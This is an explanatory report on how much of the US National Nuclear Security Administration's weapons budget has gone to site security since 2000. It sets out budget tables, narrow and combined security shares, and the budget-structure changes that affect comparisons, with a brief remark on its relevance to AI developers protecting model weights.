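# Security spending as a share of US nuclear weapons complex budgets since 2000

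## The nuclear weapons complex and the budget lines that pay for its security

The United States designs, builds and maintains its nuclear warheads at eight sites, which the federal government owns and private contractors run. The work is overseen and funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE) but runs largely on its own. One line in NNSA's budget, Defense Nuclear Security, covers most of the cost of protecting the sites, including armed guards, fences and sensors, security clearances, control of secret documents, and counting of plutonium. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided $1,245.4 million for that line, about 6 percent of the account that funds the weapons work as a whole.

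The percentage is easy to compute but fairly easy to misread, because other NNSA budget lines also pay for protection and more than one total could serve as the denominator. It may still appeal as a benchmark to an AI developer that expects foreign governments to try to steal its models, because that developer's problem is somewhat like a weapons laboratory's.

Congress set up NNSA in 2000 partly because of concerns about security in the weapons complex, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). The Research Service groups the complex's eight sites into three laboratories, four production sites and the former test site in Nevada. The staff numbers below are its rounded counts of permanent employees as of October 2024.

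| Site | State | Main weapons work | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | New Mexico | Warhead design; plutonium pits (the cores of warheads) | 12,800 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | California | Warhead design | 8,600 |
| Sandia National Laboratories | New Mexico, California | Design of non-nuclear parts; fitting the whole weapon together | 14,200 |
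| Kansas City National Security Campus | Missouri | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | 6,950 |
| Pantex Plant | Texas | Assembly and disassembly of warheads; high explosives | 4,600 |
| Savannah River Site | South Carolina | Tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads; a second pit plant, not yet finished | 6,400 |
| Y-12 National Security Complex | Tennessee | Uranium and lithium parts | 6,800 |
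| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada | Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion | 3,240 |

A site's security costs depend mainly on whether it holds special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service names Los Alamos, Nevada, Pantex and Y-12 as the sites where contracted guard forces protect such material. Kansas City makes only non-nuclear parts, so its security costs break down differently.

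Nearly everyone in the table works for a management and operating contractor, the company or consortium that runs a government-owned site for DOE. Honeywell subsidiaries run Sandia and Kansas City, for example, and Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California together run Los Alamos. NNSA's own federal staff is only about 2,000 people. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts spending through these contracts at more than $20 billion a year. It also reports that NNSA has traditionally signed one all-encompassing contract per site. Since 2014 NNSA has split some work out as separate items, but not often, and the items still in progress are construction projects. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about what a site spends on guards from the size of its contract, and the budget is a better source.

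### Requests, enacted amounts and the four accounts

A federal fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 began in October 2025. Contracts tend to follow the same calendar. For example, NNSA's latest extension of the Savannah River contract ends on September 30, 2027, the last day of FY2027 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*).

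The budget tables show both requests, which are the amounts the President asks Congress for, and enacted amounts, which Congress provides by law. Congress normally passes an annual defense authorization act, which approves programs and funding levels, and a separate Energy and Water Development appropriations act, which provides the money. "Enacted" refers to the appropriations act. Requested and enacted amounts can differ noticeably. For FY2021, NNSA requested $826.9 million for Defense Nuclear Security and Congress appropriated $789 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2022).

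The gap between requested and enacted funding may be much wider for FY2027. NNSA requested $32.80 billion across all its programs. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $27.07 billion, 17 percent less, and the Senate's committee had not reported a bill by mid-July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Any FY2027 percentage calculated from the request is therefore based on proposed funding.

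An enacted amount can also differ from the amount spent that year. The appropriation language that NNSA proposed for its weapons account in FY2027 would keep nearly all of the money available until NNSA spends it, so some of one year's appropriation could pay for work in a later year.

NNSA has four appropriation accounts. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*, part of the FY2027 budget documents, gives these enacted amounts for FY2026:

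| Account | What it pays for | FY2026 enacted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | Warheads, their production, the research behind them, infrastructure, security | 20,378.0 |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | Work against the spread of nuclear weapons and against nuclear terrorism | 2,367.0 |
| Naval Reactors | Reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers | 2,134.0 |
| Federal Salaries and Expenses | NNSA's own federal staff | 525.0 |
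| Total | | 25,404.0 |

Weapons Activities accounts for 80 percent of the total and includes Defense Nuclear Security. Other names containing "security" can mislead. "Nuclear security" in the agency's title means national security in general. The nonproliferation account includes a program called Global Material Security ($525.3 million enacted for FY2026), which works largely on nuclear security and smuggling in other countries, and none of its funding pays for guarding US weapons plants.

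Defense Nuclear Security is the fifth-largest item in Weapons Activities, with $1,245.4 million enacted for FY2026. The largest is Stockpile Management, which maintains and modernizes the warheads ($5,906.3 million), followed by Production Modernization, which rebuilds the factories ($5,327.2 million). Infrastructure and research each received a little over $3.3 billion. Security received about as much as that year's most expensive warhead program, the W80-4 life extension ($1,259.0 million).

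The tax and spending law of 2025 gave NNSA a further $3,885 million, and NNSA expected to commit most of it during FY2026. All of it was for Weapons Activities, but none went to Defense Nuclear Security. NNSA lists this money separately from the enacted FY2026 amount in its tables and leaves it out of its year-to-year comparisons.

### What Defense Nuclear Security buys

NNSA's *Weapons Activities*, the FY2027 budget volume for the account, divides the security line into six elements. The percentages here are calculated from NNSA's dollar amounts.

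| Element | FY2026 enacted ($ million) | Percentage of Defense Nuclear Security |
|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 666.0 | 53.5 |
| Physical security systems | 235.4 | 18.9 |
| Security program operations and planning | 123.4 | 9.9 |
| Information security | 80.0 | 6.4 |
| Personnel security | 76.8 | 6.2 |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | 63.8 | 5.1 |
| Total | 1,245.4 | 100.0 |

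**Protective forces** are the more than 2,200 armed, uniformed guards who protect over 6,000 buildings and about 60,000 workers. Dividing the FY2026 amount by 2,200 gives roughly $300,000 per officer, which pays for training, weapons, ammunition, vehicles, facilities and performance tests of the guard force as well as salaries. People are clearly the main expense in this line, and NNSA cites higher wage rates for guards and other contractor staff among its reasons for requesting more in FY2027.

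**Physical security systems** include intrusion sensors and cameras, access controls, barriers that slow attackers down, dogs that detect explosives, and defenses against drones. Much of the work in this category is replacing old equipment. Many of the systems are well past their design life, and NNSA has a dedicated program to renew barriers, sensors, lighting and power supplies, starting with those most likely to fail. It is also replacing Argus, an aging security system that Livermore manages centrally, with Caerus at the sites that hold Category I quantities of special nuclear material, the amounts that need the strongest protection.

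**Security program operations and planning** funds administrative work, including the approved security plan that every site contractor must have. The plan sets out the contractor's protective measures and the resources they need. This element also pays for risk and vulnerability assessments, tests of whether the measures work, incident reports, responses to auditors, and checks on whether companies bidding for sensitive work are under foreign ownership or influence.

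The $80.0 million for **information security** covers rules on what is secret, the physical protection and control of classified matter, searches for listening devices and similar surveillance, and work practices that keep sensitive details from leaking. The defense of computer networks has a separate budget line elsewhere in Weapons Activities.

**Personnel security** covers clearances, badges and visitors, including foreign nationals visiting a laboratory or on longer assignment there. It also funds the Human Reliability Program, which requires people in especially sensitive jobs to undergo continuing medical evaluation in addition to holding a clearance. This part of the budget most directly addresses threats from insiders who already have badges.

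**Nuclear material control and accountability** is bookkeeping for plutonium, uranium and other nuclear materials. Staff measure the material, seal it in containers, watch it, and take physical inventory to check the amounts on hand against the records. An AI company has no exact counterpart, though keeping track of every copy of a valuable file is perhaps loosely similar.

The FY2026 total includes no construction, but the FY2025 enacted amount included $54.0 million for a project to shrink the high-security area at Y-12. A construction project like this can raise the security budget line for a year or two without any change in the number of guards.

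The line also leaves out security costs that the laboratories charge to customers outside their main DOE program, such as other government agencies, so it slightly understates what security at the sites costs. Budget documents call this practice full cost recovery. In the FY2026 request, NNSA estimated these charges at $51.2 million across the complex, more than half of it at Sandia.

### The narrow share and the combined share

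Two ratios cover most of what one would want to compare over time. The first uses the security line alone:

Narrow share = Defense Nuclear Security ÷ Weapons Activities

The second adds the defense of computer networks:

Combined share = (Defense Nuclear Security + cybersecurity subtotal) ÷ Weapons Activities

For FY2026, the narrow share is 6.1 percent (1,245.4 ÷ 20,378.0, in millions of enacted dollars). NNSA does not publish this figure, which is calculated from the agency's table. Adding $356.6 million in enacted cybersecurity funding to the numerator gives a combined share of 7.9 percent. The numerator includes only the cybersecurity subtotal because the larger line that contains it, Information Technology and Cybersecurity, also pays for ordinary networks and office computing.

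Neither ratio includes Secure Transportation Asset, the line for the armed convoys that move warheads and nuclear material between sites. Moving warheads is part of production work, but there is a decent case for including the line because the convoys use specialized trucks and armed crews to protect against attack.

Other denominators are defensible and give lower shares. The same $1,245.4 million is 4.9 percent of NNSA's whole enacted budget for FY2026, and 5.1 percent of Weapons Activities plus the $3,885 million from the 2025 law. Weapons Activities without the extra money seems the best denominator for most purposes, because the security line is part of that appropriation and a one-time addition does not distort the share. But "about 5 percent" and "about 6 percent" may both be correct readings of the FY2026 table.

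A share can also fall while spending rises, as in the FY2027 request. NNSA asked for $1,305.8 million for Defense Nuclear Security, $60.4 million (about 5 percent) more than Congress had enacted for FY2026. It asked for $27,441.2 million for Weapons Activities as a whole, an increase of 35 percent. The narrow share in the request is therefore 4.8 percent, down from 6.1 percent enacted the year before, although the guards and their equipment would get more money than ever. NNSA would have had to request about $1,677 million for security to hold the share at its FY2026 level. Nearly half of the growth in Weapons Activities is in Production Modernization, which includes $1,946.5 million for the plutonium plant at Savannah River. That plant is still under construction and has no plutonium on site, so it presumably needs far fewer guards now than it will once shipments begin.

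## Appropriations tables: the security line against Weapons Activities, 2001 to 2027

The fall from 6.1 percent in FY2026 to 4.8 percent in the FY2027 request repeats an earlier decline on a smaller scale. In FY2008, enacted security funding was 14.3 percent of Weapons Activities, in a budget line that apparently included cybersecurity. By FY2021 the narrow share was 5.1 percent. Security spending was roughly similar in both years, but Weapons Activities had grown to 2.4 times its FY2008 size. The security line then grew faster than the account in every year but one, raising the share to 6.1 percent by FY2026.

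The amounts in this table are in millions of current dollars, and the shares are calculated from them. A dash marks an unconfirmed amount, not a year without security funding.

| Fiscal year | Status | Security line | Weapons Activities | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | Gap | – | – | – |
| 2007 | Enacted; older line, apparently with cybersecurity | 761.2 | 6,258.6 | 12.2 |
| 2008 | Enacted; older line, apparently with cybersecurity | 899.5 | 6,297.5 | 14.3 |
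| 2009–2016 | Gap | – | – | – |
| 2017 | Enacted; security line unconfirmed | – | 9,318.1 | – |
| 2018 | Enacted; security line unconfirmed | – | 10,642.1 | – |
| 2019 | Enacted; security line unconfirmed | – | 11,100.0 | – |
| 2020 | Enacted; security line inferred | about 775 | 12,457 | about 6.2 |
| 2021 | Enacted | 789.1 | 15,345.0 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | Enacted | 844.1 | 15,920.0 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | Enacted | 872.1 | 17,116.1 | 5.1 |
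| 2024 | Enacted | 1,038.4 | 19,108.0 | 5.4 |
| 2025 | Enacted | 1,084.1 | 19,293.0 | 5.6 |
| 2026 | Enacted | 1,245.4 | 20,378.0 | 6.1 |
| 2027 | Request | 1,305.8 | 27,441.2 | 4.8 |

The FY2020 security amount of about $775 million is inferred from the Congressional Research Service, which reports that the FY2021 request of $826.9 million was nearly 7 percent above the FY2020 budget.

The enacted amount for each year since FY2021 comes from DOE's budget volume for one or two fiscal years later. The FY2021 amount comes from the Department of Energy's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022), and the FY2022 amount comes from its *FY 2024 Congressional Justification* (2023). An earlier volume can give the wrong number. Congress often misses the October 1 start of the fiscal year and passes a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous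 year's rate. If the CR is still in force when DOE prepares its next request, DOE fills the current-year column with an "annualized CR" amount, which for the security line repeats the previous year's figure.

The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) lists an annualized $872.1 million for security in FY2024, the same as in FY2023. The department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) gives the final amount as $1,038.4 million. Anyone relying on the annualized figure would miss a 19 percent increase, the largest since FY2021.

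Weapons Activities also has two possible totals in some years. The programs in the account added up to $17,512.1 million in FY2023, but Congress covered $396.0 million of that with money left over from earlier years and appropriated $17,116.1 million. The narrow share is 5.0 percent of the program total and 5.1 percent of the appropriated amount. In FY2024 the leftover money was $113.6 million, and the share rounds to 5.4 percent with either total. The table uses the appropriated amount throughout.

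### Numerator and denominator

A share can change because security funding changes, because the rest of the account changes, or both. The arithmetic for separating the two is simple:

Growth factor of the share = growth factor of security ÷ growth factor of Weapons Activities

From FY2021 to FY2026, for example, enacted security funding grew by a factor of 1.58 and Weapons Activities by a factor of 1.33. The ratio of these factors is 1.19, so the security share rose by about 19 percent of its starting value, from 5.1 to 6.1 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for the other periods the series can support.

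| Period | Change in security | Change in Weapons Activities | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2007 to FY2008, enacted, older line | +18.2% | +0.6% | 12.2 to 14.3 |
| FY2008 to FY2026, enacted, security plus cybersecurity | +78.1% | +223.6% | 14.3 to 7.9 |
| FY2020 to FY2021, enacted | about +2% | +23.2% | about 6.2 to 5.1 |
| FY2021 to FY2026, enacted | +57.8% | +32.8% | 5.1 to 6.1 |
| FY2026 enacted to FY2027 request | +4.8% | +34.7% | 6.1 to 4.8 |

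Inflation doesn't affect the share, because it reduces the real value of both amounts in the same proportion. The constant-dollar figures below show whether security funding grew after inflation, using rounded changes in US consumer prices. They are approximate, since guards' wages and construction costs don't necessarily follow consumer prices.

### From FY2007 to FY2020

The blanks for FY2001 to FY2006 cover the years when DOE revised its threat standards after the September 2001 attacks, one of the reasons given for higher security spending. The series therefore can't show how much the share rose or how much of the rise came from higher security spending. FY2008 has the highest share in the table, but FY2009 is missing and may have been higher.

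The one step visible in this period came entirely from security. Between FY2007 and FY2008, the security line grew by $138.3 million while Weapons Activities as a whole grew by $38.9 million, so the rest of the account shrank by about $99 million. After adjusting for consumer price inflation of about 4 percent, security funding rose by about 13 percent and Weapons Activities fell slightly.

The totals for these two years appear to include cybersecurity money, so their closest recent counterpart is the combined share for security and cybersecurity, which was 7.9 percent of enacted Weapons Activities in FY2026. NNSA's current cybersecurity subtotal may leave out work that the FY2008 line covered. Adding the whole Information Technology and Cybersecurity line to the security line, ordinary office computing included, gives an upper limit of $1,933.4 million for FY2026, or 9.5 percent of Weapons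 Activities. The same calculation gives 7.5 percent for FY2021 enacted and 8.2 percent for the FY2027 request. All of these are well below 12.2 percent, so the treatment of cybersecurity can't explain most of the fall since FY2008.

The FY2008 share of 14.3 percent includes cybersecurity and the narrow FY2026 share of 6.1 percent does not, so comparing them doesn't establish that security's share fell by more than half. Cybersecurity was 22 percent of the combined total in FY2026. If it had been the same fraction in FY2008, the narrow share that year would have been about 11 percent. Cybersecurity was presumably a smaller part of the total then, which would make the narrow share higher.

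Security's share fell because Weapons Activities grew much faster than security spending. If security, including cybersecurity, had kept its FY2008 share, it would have received about $2,911 million in FY2026. Congress provided $1,602.0 million. Consumer prices rose by roughly 50 to 55 percent over those 18 years, so in constant dollars security including cybersecurity grew by roughly 15 to 19 percent, while Weapons Activities slightly more than doubled.

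The growth in Weapons Activities came late in the period. In January 2010 Joe Biden, then vice president, wrote that the administration would request $7 billion for FY2011, $600 million more than Congress had appropriated for FY2010. That puts FY2010 at about $6.4 billion, barely above FY2008. The Congressional Research Service describes slower growth after the Budget Control Act of 2011, which capped federal spending, and then much larger requests starting in FY2017. The account grew by 34 percent between FY2017 and FY2020, from $9,318.1 million to $12,457 million. The Research Service notes that most of the increase requested for FY2018 was for warhead life extensions and research and development.

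Security's exact share of Weapons Activities is missing for FY2017 through FY2019, but it can be estimated. For those years the Congressional Research Service reports one combined amount for four lines: Defense Nuclear Security, Secure Transportation Asset, Information Technology and Cybersecurity, and old contractor pensions. Together they made up 14.6 percent of enacted Weapons Activities in FY2017, so security's share cannot have been higher. From FY2020 to FY2026, Defense Nuclear Security made up between 49 and 53 percent of the same four lines. If the same ratio held earlier, its share of Weapons Activities was between 7 and 8 percent in FY2017 and about 6 percent in FY2019. The main table leaves these figures out because they are estimates from a ratio that is only fairly stable. They suggest that a good part of the decline happened before FY2017, in years the table leaves blank. Those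 years include the period after the 2012 intrusion at Y-12, which is another reason given for changes in security spending.

### The jump in FY2021

The narrow share then fell by about one percentage point between FY2020 and FY2021. Congress increased Weapons Activities by $2.9 billion, and roughly $15 million of that, about 0.5 percent, was for Defense Nuclear Security.

NNSA had not planned for an increase of this size. In its FY2020 documents, it expected to request $12.8 billion for Weapons Activities in FY2021, but it ended up requesting $15.6 billion, and Congress provided $15.3 billion. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran NNSA at the time, told a House subcommittee that the money would help repair decades of neglect. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports, based on internal government documents, that a substantial part of the increase was needed to cover cost overruns NNSA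 had not disclosed.

Which account is nearer the truth matters little for the security share. Warheads and factories had become more expensive, and a cost overrun on a warhead program lowers security's share just as a cut to the guard force would. In FY2021 the security line rose slightly even though its share fell, and NNSA had asked for $38 million more than it got, so the lower percentage does not mean that NNSA had decided to spend less on protection.

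### The recovery from FY2021 to FY2026

Over the next five years, enacted security funding rose by $456.3 million, to $1,245.4 million. Most of the increase came in FY2024 ($166.3 million) and FY2026 ($161.3 million).

| Fiscal year, enacted | Change in security line | Change in Weapons Activities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +7.0% | +3.7% |
| 2023 | +3.3% | +7.5% |
| 2024 | +19.1% | +11.6% |
| 2025 | +4.4% | +1.0% |
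| 2026 | +14.9% | +5.6% |

Weapons Activities grew faster than security only in FY2023, when the narrow share fell from 5.3 to 5.1 percent. Over the whole period, about 9 cents of every dollar added to Weapons Activities went to Defense Nuclear Security, well above its average share, which is why the average rose.

Consumer prices rose by 20 to 25 percent from FY2021 to FY2026. After inflation, the security line grew by 26 to 32 percent and Weapons Activities by 6 to 11 percent. Inflation therefore accounted for most of the current-dollar growth in Weapons Activities and about half of that in the security line.

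The security line also outgrew the big weapons programs. Between FY2021 and FY2026, enacted funding for Defense Nuclear Security rose by 58 percent, compared with 38 percent for Stockpile Management, 36 percent for Production Modernization, and 32 percent for Infrastructure and Operations. Only Information Technology and Cybersecurity grew faster, at 88 percent. NNSA has moved some projects between programs since FY2021, so the figures for the big programs are less exact than those for security.

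In both its FY2021 and FY2022 requests, NNSA attributed the increase in security spending to expansion across the complex, including the production of plutonium pits. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives much the same reason and names pit production at Los Alamos and Savannah River, the expansion at Kansas City, and the move toward operations at a new uranium plant at Y-12. If NNSA is right, security spending follows weapons work with a delay, because construction money increases the Weapons Activities total first and guards are added when a building is close to opening. Five years of data are consistent with this explanation but are too few to establish it.

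The FY2025 amount includes the $54.0 million construction project at Y-12. Enacted security funding for running costs alone was $1,030.1 million, or 5.3 percent of Weapons Activities instead of 5.6 percent. FY2026 had no security construction, so funding for running costs rose 21 percent that year, compared with 15 percent for total security funding.

The FY2025 request moved $173 million into Weapons Activities from DOE's environmental cleanup budget because NNSA was taking over management of the Savannah River Site. The transfer is under 1 percent of the account, so it hardly affects the denominator.

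### Requested shares and enacted shares

Requests are available earlier than enacted amounts, and it would be convenient if they gave the same answer. Until FY2025 they nearly did.

| Fiscal year | Share in the request (%) | Enacted share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 2024 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2025 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 2026 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 2027 | 4.8 | – |

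The largest gap in the first five years was about a third of a percentage point, in FY2025. NNSA requested $1,180.0 million for security that year, but Congress funded the government through a full-year continuing resolution rather than a regular appropriations bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities* (2025), the law gave Weapons Activities $556 million less than NNSA had requested. Security was 6 percent of the Weapons Activities request but accounted for $95.9 million of the shortfall, or about 17 percent.

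For FY2026, Congress provided exactly the $1,245.4 million that NNSA requested for security. The enacted share is still more than a percentage point above the requested share, an apparent reversal that comes entirely from the denominator. The request for Weapons Activities included $4,782 million that the administration expected from a separate law, which Congress had not yet passed. Without that money, the requested share was 6.2 percent, close to the enacted 6.1 percent.

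### What the 2025 reconciliation money does to the share

The separate law was the 2025 tax and spending law, a reconciliation act. The Senate can pass this type of budget law by simple majority, and it is separate from the annual appropriations bills. The law provided $3,885 million for NNSA, less than the administration had assumed. The largest amounts were $1,000 million to speed up construction, $750 million each for two groups of production programs (one for plutonium and explosives, the other mainly for uranium and lithium), and $540 million for overdue maintenance. None of the money was for Defense Nuclear Security, so counting it in any year can only lower security's share.

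How much it lowers the share depends on the year in which one counts it:

| Treatment of the $3,885 million | FY2025 enacted share (%) | FY2026 enacted share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Count all of it in FY2026 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Count all of it in FY2025, when Congress passed the law | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Spread it evenly over FY2026 to FY2029 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The even spread is included because the money remains available through FY2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is probably the least realistic option, since NNSA expected to commit most of the money in FY2026. NNSA will use some of it later. For example, of the $400 million for a sea-launched cruise missile warhead, NNSA planned to use $272.3 million for FY2026 needs and the remaining $127.7 million no later than FY2027.

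NNSA's FY2027 request for Weapons Activities is 35 percent above the regular FY2026 appropriation, and the narrow share falls by 1.4 percentage points. With the 2025 reconciliation money added to FY2026, the increase is 13 percent and the share falls by 0.4 points, from 5.1 to 4.8 percent. Roughly 70 percent of the apparent fall therefore comes from leaving that money out of FY2026. NNSA is in effect asking Congress to make the one-time increase permanent and add to it.

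That still leaves a small decline, and security looks like a low priority for growth in this request. Defense Nuclear Security gets less than 1 cent of each dollar NNSA wants to add to the regular FY2026 appropriation. Its 5 percent increase is the smallest of any continuing program line in the account, followed by Stockpile Management at 9 percent.

### Where the FY2027 appropriation stands

The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill on May 20, 2026. The bill would provide $22,068.5 million for Weapons Activities, 20 percent less than NNSA requested but 8 percent more than the regular FY2026 appropriation. The committee noted that NNSA had not yet committed $2.61 billion of its Weapons Activities money.

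The Congressional Research Service does not give the bill's amount for Defense Nuclear Security, so the share depends on the amount assumed. The full request of $1,305.8 million would be 5.9 percent of the committee's total, and the FY2026 enacted amount of $1,245.4 million would be 5.6 percent. Cutting the security request by 20 percent, in line with the whole account, would leave the share at 4.8 percent but reduce security funding to about $1,050 million, $195 million below FY2026. Security seems likely to receive less than its full request, because the committee's bill cuts many Weapons Activities programs and spares only Stockpile Management.

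The two armed services committees stayed much closer to NNSA's request. The House committee's defense authorization bill would authorize $27,586.2 million for Weapons Activities, and the Senate committee's bill $27,016.0 million. If security is funded at the requested amount, its share would be 4.7 percent under the House bill and 4.8 percent under the Senate bill. However, authorization bills don't provide money, and the $5 billion gap between them and the House appropriations bill makes the final Weapons Activities total very uncertain.

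The main table's 4.8 percent for FY2027 is a share of NNSA's request. No enacted security amount is confirmed as of December 2026 for the fiscal year, which began on October 1. As of July 14, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee had not reported a bill, and Congress had enacted neither an appropriation nor an authorization act for FY2027. If a continuing resolution held security and Weapons Activities at their FY2026 rates, the share would stay at 6.1 percent while the resolution lasted.

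### The plan through FY2031

NNSA's request also includes planned amounts for the four following years. In millions of current dollars:

| Fiscal year | Defense Nuclear Security | Weapons Activities | Narrow share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 request | 1,305.8 | 27,441.2 | 4.76 |
| 2028 plan | 1,331.9 | 27,985.8 | 4.76 |
| 2029 plan | 1,358.5 | 28,543.2 | 4.76 |
| 2030 plan | 1,385.7 | 29,111.3 | 4.76 |
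| 2031 plan | 1,413.4 | 29,693.6 | 4.76 |

The share is constant to two decimal places because NNSA increases both amounts by 2 percent a year. NNSA probably applied a standard growth rate to the FY2027 request and will work out the details in later budgets, since a forecast based on guard posts, equipment replacement and new facilities would be unlikely to grow so evenly. If prices also rise by 2 percent a year, security funding stays flat in real terms through FY2031, even though NNSA plans to move new plutonium and uranium facilities toward operation during those years.

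The accuracy of older plans gives some idea of how far to trust this one. NNSA published planned amounts for FY2027 three times between 2022 and 2024, and each can be compared with the eventual request (again in millions of current dollars).

| Budget volume | Security planned for FY2027 | Weapons Activities planned for FY2027 | Narrow share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 1,049.2 | 17,633.4 | 5.95 |
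| FY2024 | 1,104.5 | 20,285.7 | 5.44 |
| FY2025 | 1,202.7 | 21,338.1 | 5.64 |
| FY2027 (actual request) | 1,305.8 | 27,441.2 | 4.76 |

Both amounts rose each time. NNSA's request for security was 24 percent above the plan in the FY2023 volume, and its request for Weapons Activities was 56 percent above. The Weapons Activities total mostly determines security's share, so the 4.76 percent planned for FY2031 is weak evidence of what Congress will fund that year. The House committee's bill would already depart from the plan in FY2027.

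## Budget structure records: when the definition of security spending changed

Security's share of the budget is hard to compare across these 25 years because the security line has not always covered the same things. Since 2000, DOE and Congress have created the line, moved cybersecurity out of it, and moved staff, construction projects and probably most of one site's security into or out of it. Several of these changes shifted the share by half a percentage point or more, though none required a site to hire or dismiss guards.

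The effects in this table are calculated from dollar amounts in the budget documents, each measured against Weapons Activities for the same year.

| Change | When | Amount ($ million) | Effect on the share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security moves from overhead to its own line | FY2001 | 377.6 | From near zero to 7.5 |
| DOE adds security costs that outside customers pay | FY2002 budget | 28.9 | +0.6 |
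| Federal staff leave Weapons Activities | After FY2001 | 224.1 | +0.4 |
| Cybersecurity leaves the security line | Apparently between FY2008 and FY2017 | 356.6 in FY2026 | −1.7 |
| Y-12 construction project | In the line in FY2025, gone in FY2026 | 54.0 | +0.3 in FY2025 |
| Savannah River security grows, probably by transfer | FY2026 | about 121 | +0.6 |

### How DOE paid for guards before FY2001

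Until FY2001, laboratories and plants paid for most security indirectly. Each site charged its programs for a portion of the shared costs and paid its guards from that pool. A warhead program's budget therefore included some of the guards' wages without labeling them as security. The budget tables showed so little security spending that its calculated share would have been close to zero.

In June 2000 the White House (2000) asked Congress to give DOE a separate budget for security. It called the change critical for correcting "institutional problems" with security at DOE sites but did not describe them. It also expected direct funding to improve how the money was managed and to commit DOE to budgeting properly for security at each site.

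The White House wanted a single headquarters organization, the Office of Security and Emergency Operations, to run the whole security budget. Congress accepted direct funding but rejected central control. It told DOE to keep responsibility for security with the managers who ran the sites' work, according to the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security*, the FY2002 budget chapter for the science laboratories. The disagreement doesn't affect security's share of the weapons budget, because the weapons sites' security money would have been part of Weapons Activities either way.

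The President vetoed the first FY2001 spending bill, largely for non-fiscal reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY2001*. He signed a replacement with the same security amount on October 27, 2000.

Congress provided $377.6 million for security at the weapons sites and cut $310.8 million from the programs that had been paying for it through overhead. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 4733, Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000) gives a total of $5,015.2 million for Weapons Activities. The new security line was therefore 7.5 percent of that total, a figure missing from the main table.

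The new line was $66.8 million larger than the cut. About $20.8 million of the difference was for two construction projects, which apparently had never been funded through overhead. The other $46.0 million matches the extra amount the White House had requested for security in Weapons Activities, with offsetting cuts elsewhere in DOE. For example, Congress took $40.2 million from the nonproliferation programs and $4.4 million from Naval Reactors because they would no longer be paying for security.

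Weapons Activities took over some security costs that other accounts used to fund. If the security line had included only the $310.8 million from weapons programs and the two construction projects, it would have been 6.7 percent of a slightly smaller account. This shift added nearly one percentage point to security's share.

On paper, the weapons programs lost about 6 percent of their money. The White House argued that this would not affect their work, since they would also stop paying for security. That is right for the programs as a group, but a single program could gain or lose if its cut differed from what it had paid for security. Congress required DOE to report by January 15, 2001, on how it had divided the reduction.

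Actual security spending seems to have barely changed between FY2000 and FY2001. The Department of Energy's *Secure Transportation Asset*, a set of FY2002 budget chapters that also covers security at the weapons sites, reconstructs FY2000 spending as if the new budget line had already existed. It gives $393.8 million for FY2000 and $394.7 million for FY2001.

DOE found that the new arrangement let NNSA measure and oversee security spending better. But it also stopped the sites from moving overhead money during the year as their work changed, so security managers had to plan further ahead. DOE asked for significantly more program management money to deal with this, and that part of the line grew from $27.9 million in FY2001 to $51.4 million in FY2002. Some of the line's early growth may therefore have come from the new funding method.

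### Three totals for FY2001

When DOE changes its budget structure, it usually restates earlier years to match. Adjacent columns are then comparable, but the same year can have several correct amounts. The original FY2001 amount of $377.6 million became $394.7 million in the FY2002 budget and $411.4 million in the FY2003 budget.

| Step | Change ($ million) | FY2001 security line ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
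| Original appropriation | | 377.6 |
| Government-wide rescission (a small cut after enactment) | −0.8 | 376.8 |
| Money moved in from elsewhere in the account | +5.0 | 381.8 |
| Federal security staff at Y-12 moved out | −11.6 | 370.2 |
| Security for a test reactor in Idaho moved out | −4.4 | 365.7 |
| Security costs that outside customers pay added | +28.9 | 394.7 |
| Further restatement in the FY2003 budget, cause unconfirmed | +16.8 | 411.4 |

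The first amount is 7.5 percent of the conference report's total for Weapons Activities, the second is 7.9 percent and the third is 8.2 percent. Cybersecurity accounts for $2.2 million of the $16.8 million difference between the second and third amounts, and clearances account for $0.4 million. Construction is the same in both budgets, so most of the difference must be in guards, equipment and other physical security work.

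The $28.9 million for outside customers followed an instruction from Congress. For FY2001, Congress gave DOE a one-time increase of $40 million to cover security for such work, expecting the customers to pay it back. From FY2002 on, it wanted DOE's security budget to include these amounts. NNSA's current security line excludes them, so they must be subtracted from the FY2001 figure to compare it with a recent year.

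The contents of Weapons Activities, the denominator of the security share, have also changed. In FY2001, the account included $224.1 million for program direction, the budget term for federal salaries and related office costs. NNSA now pays most of its federal staff from a separate account. The year of that move is unconfirmed, but Congress created a $10 million account for the new NNSA Administrator's office in FY2001. Weapons Activities also gained $56.3 million that year for nuclear emergency response teams, which lowered the security share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

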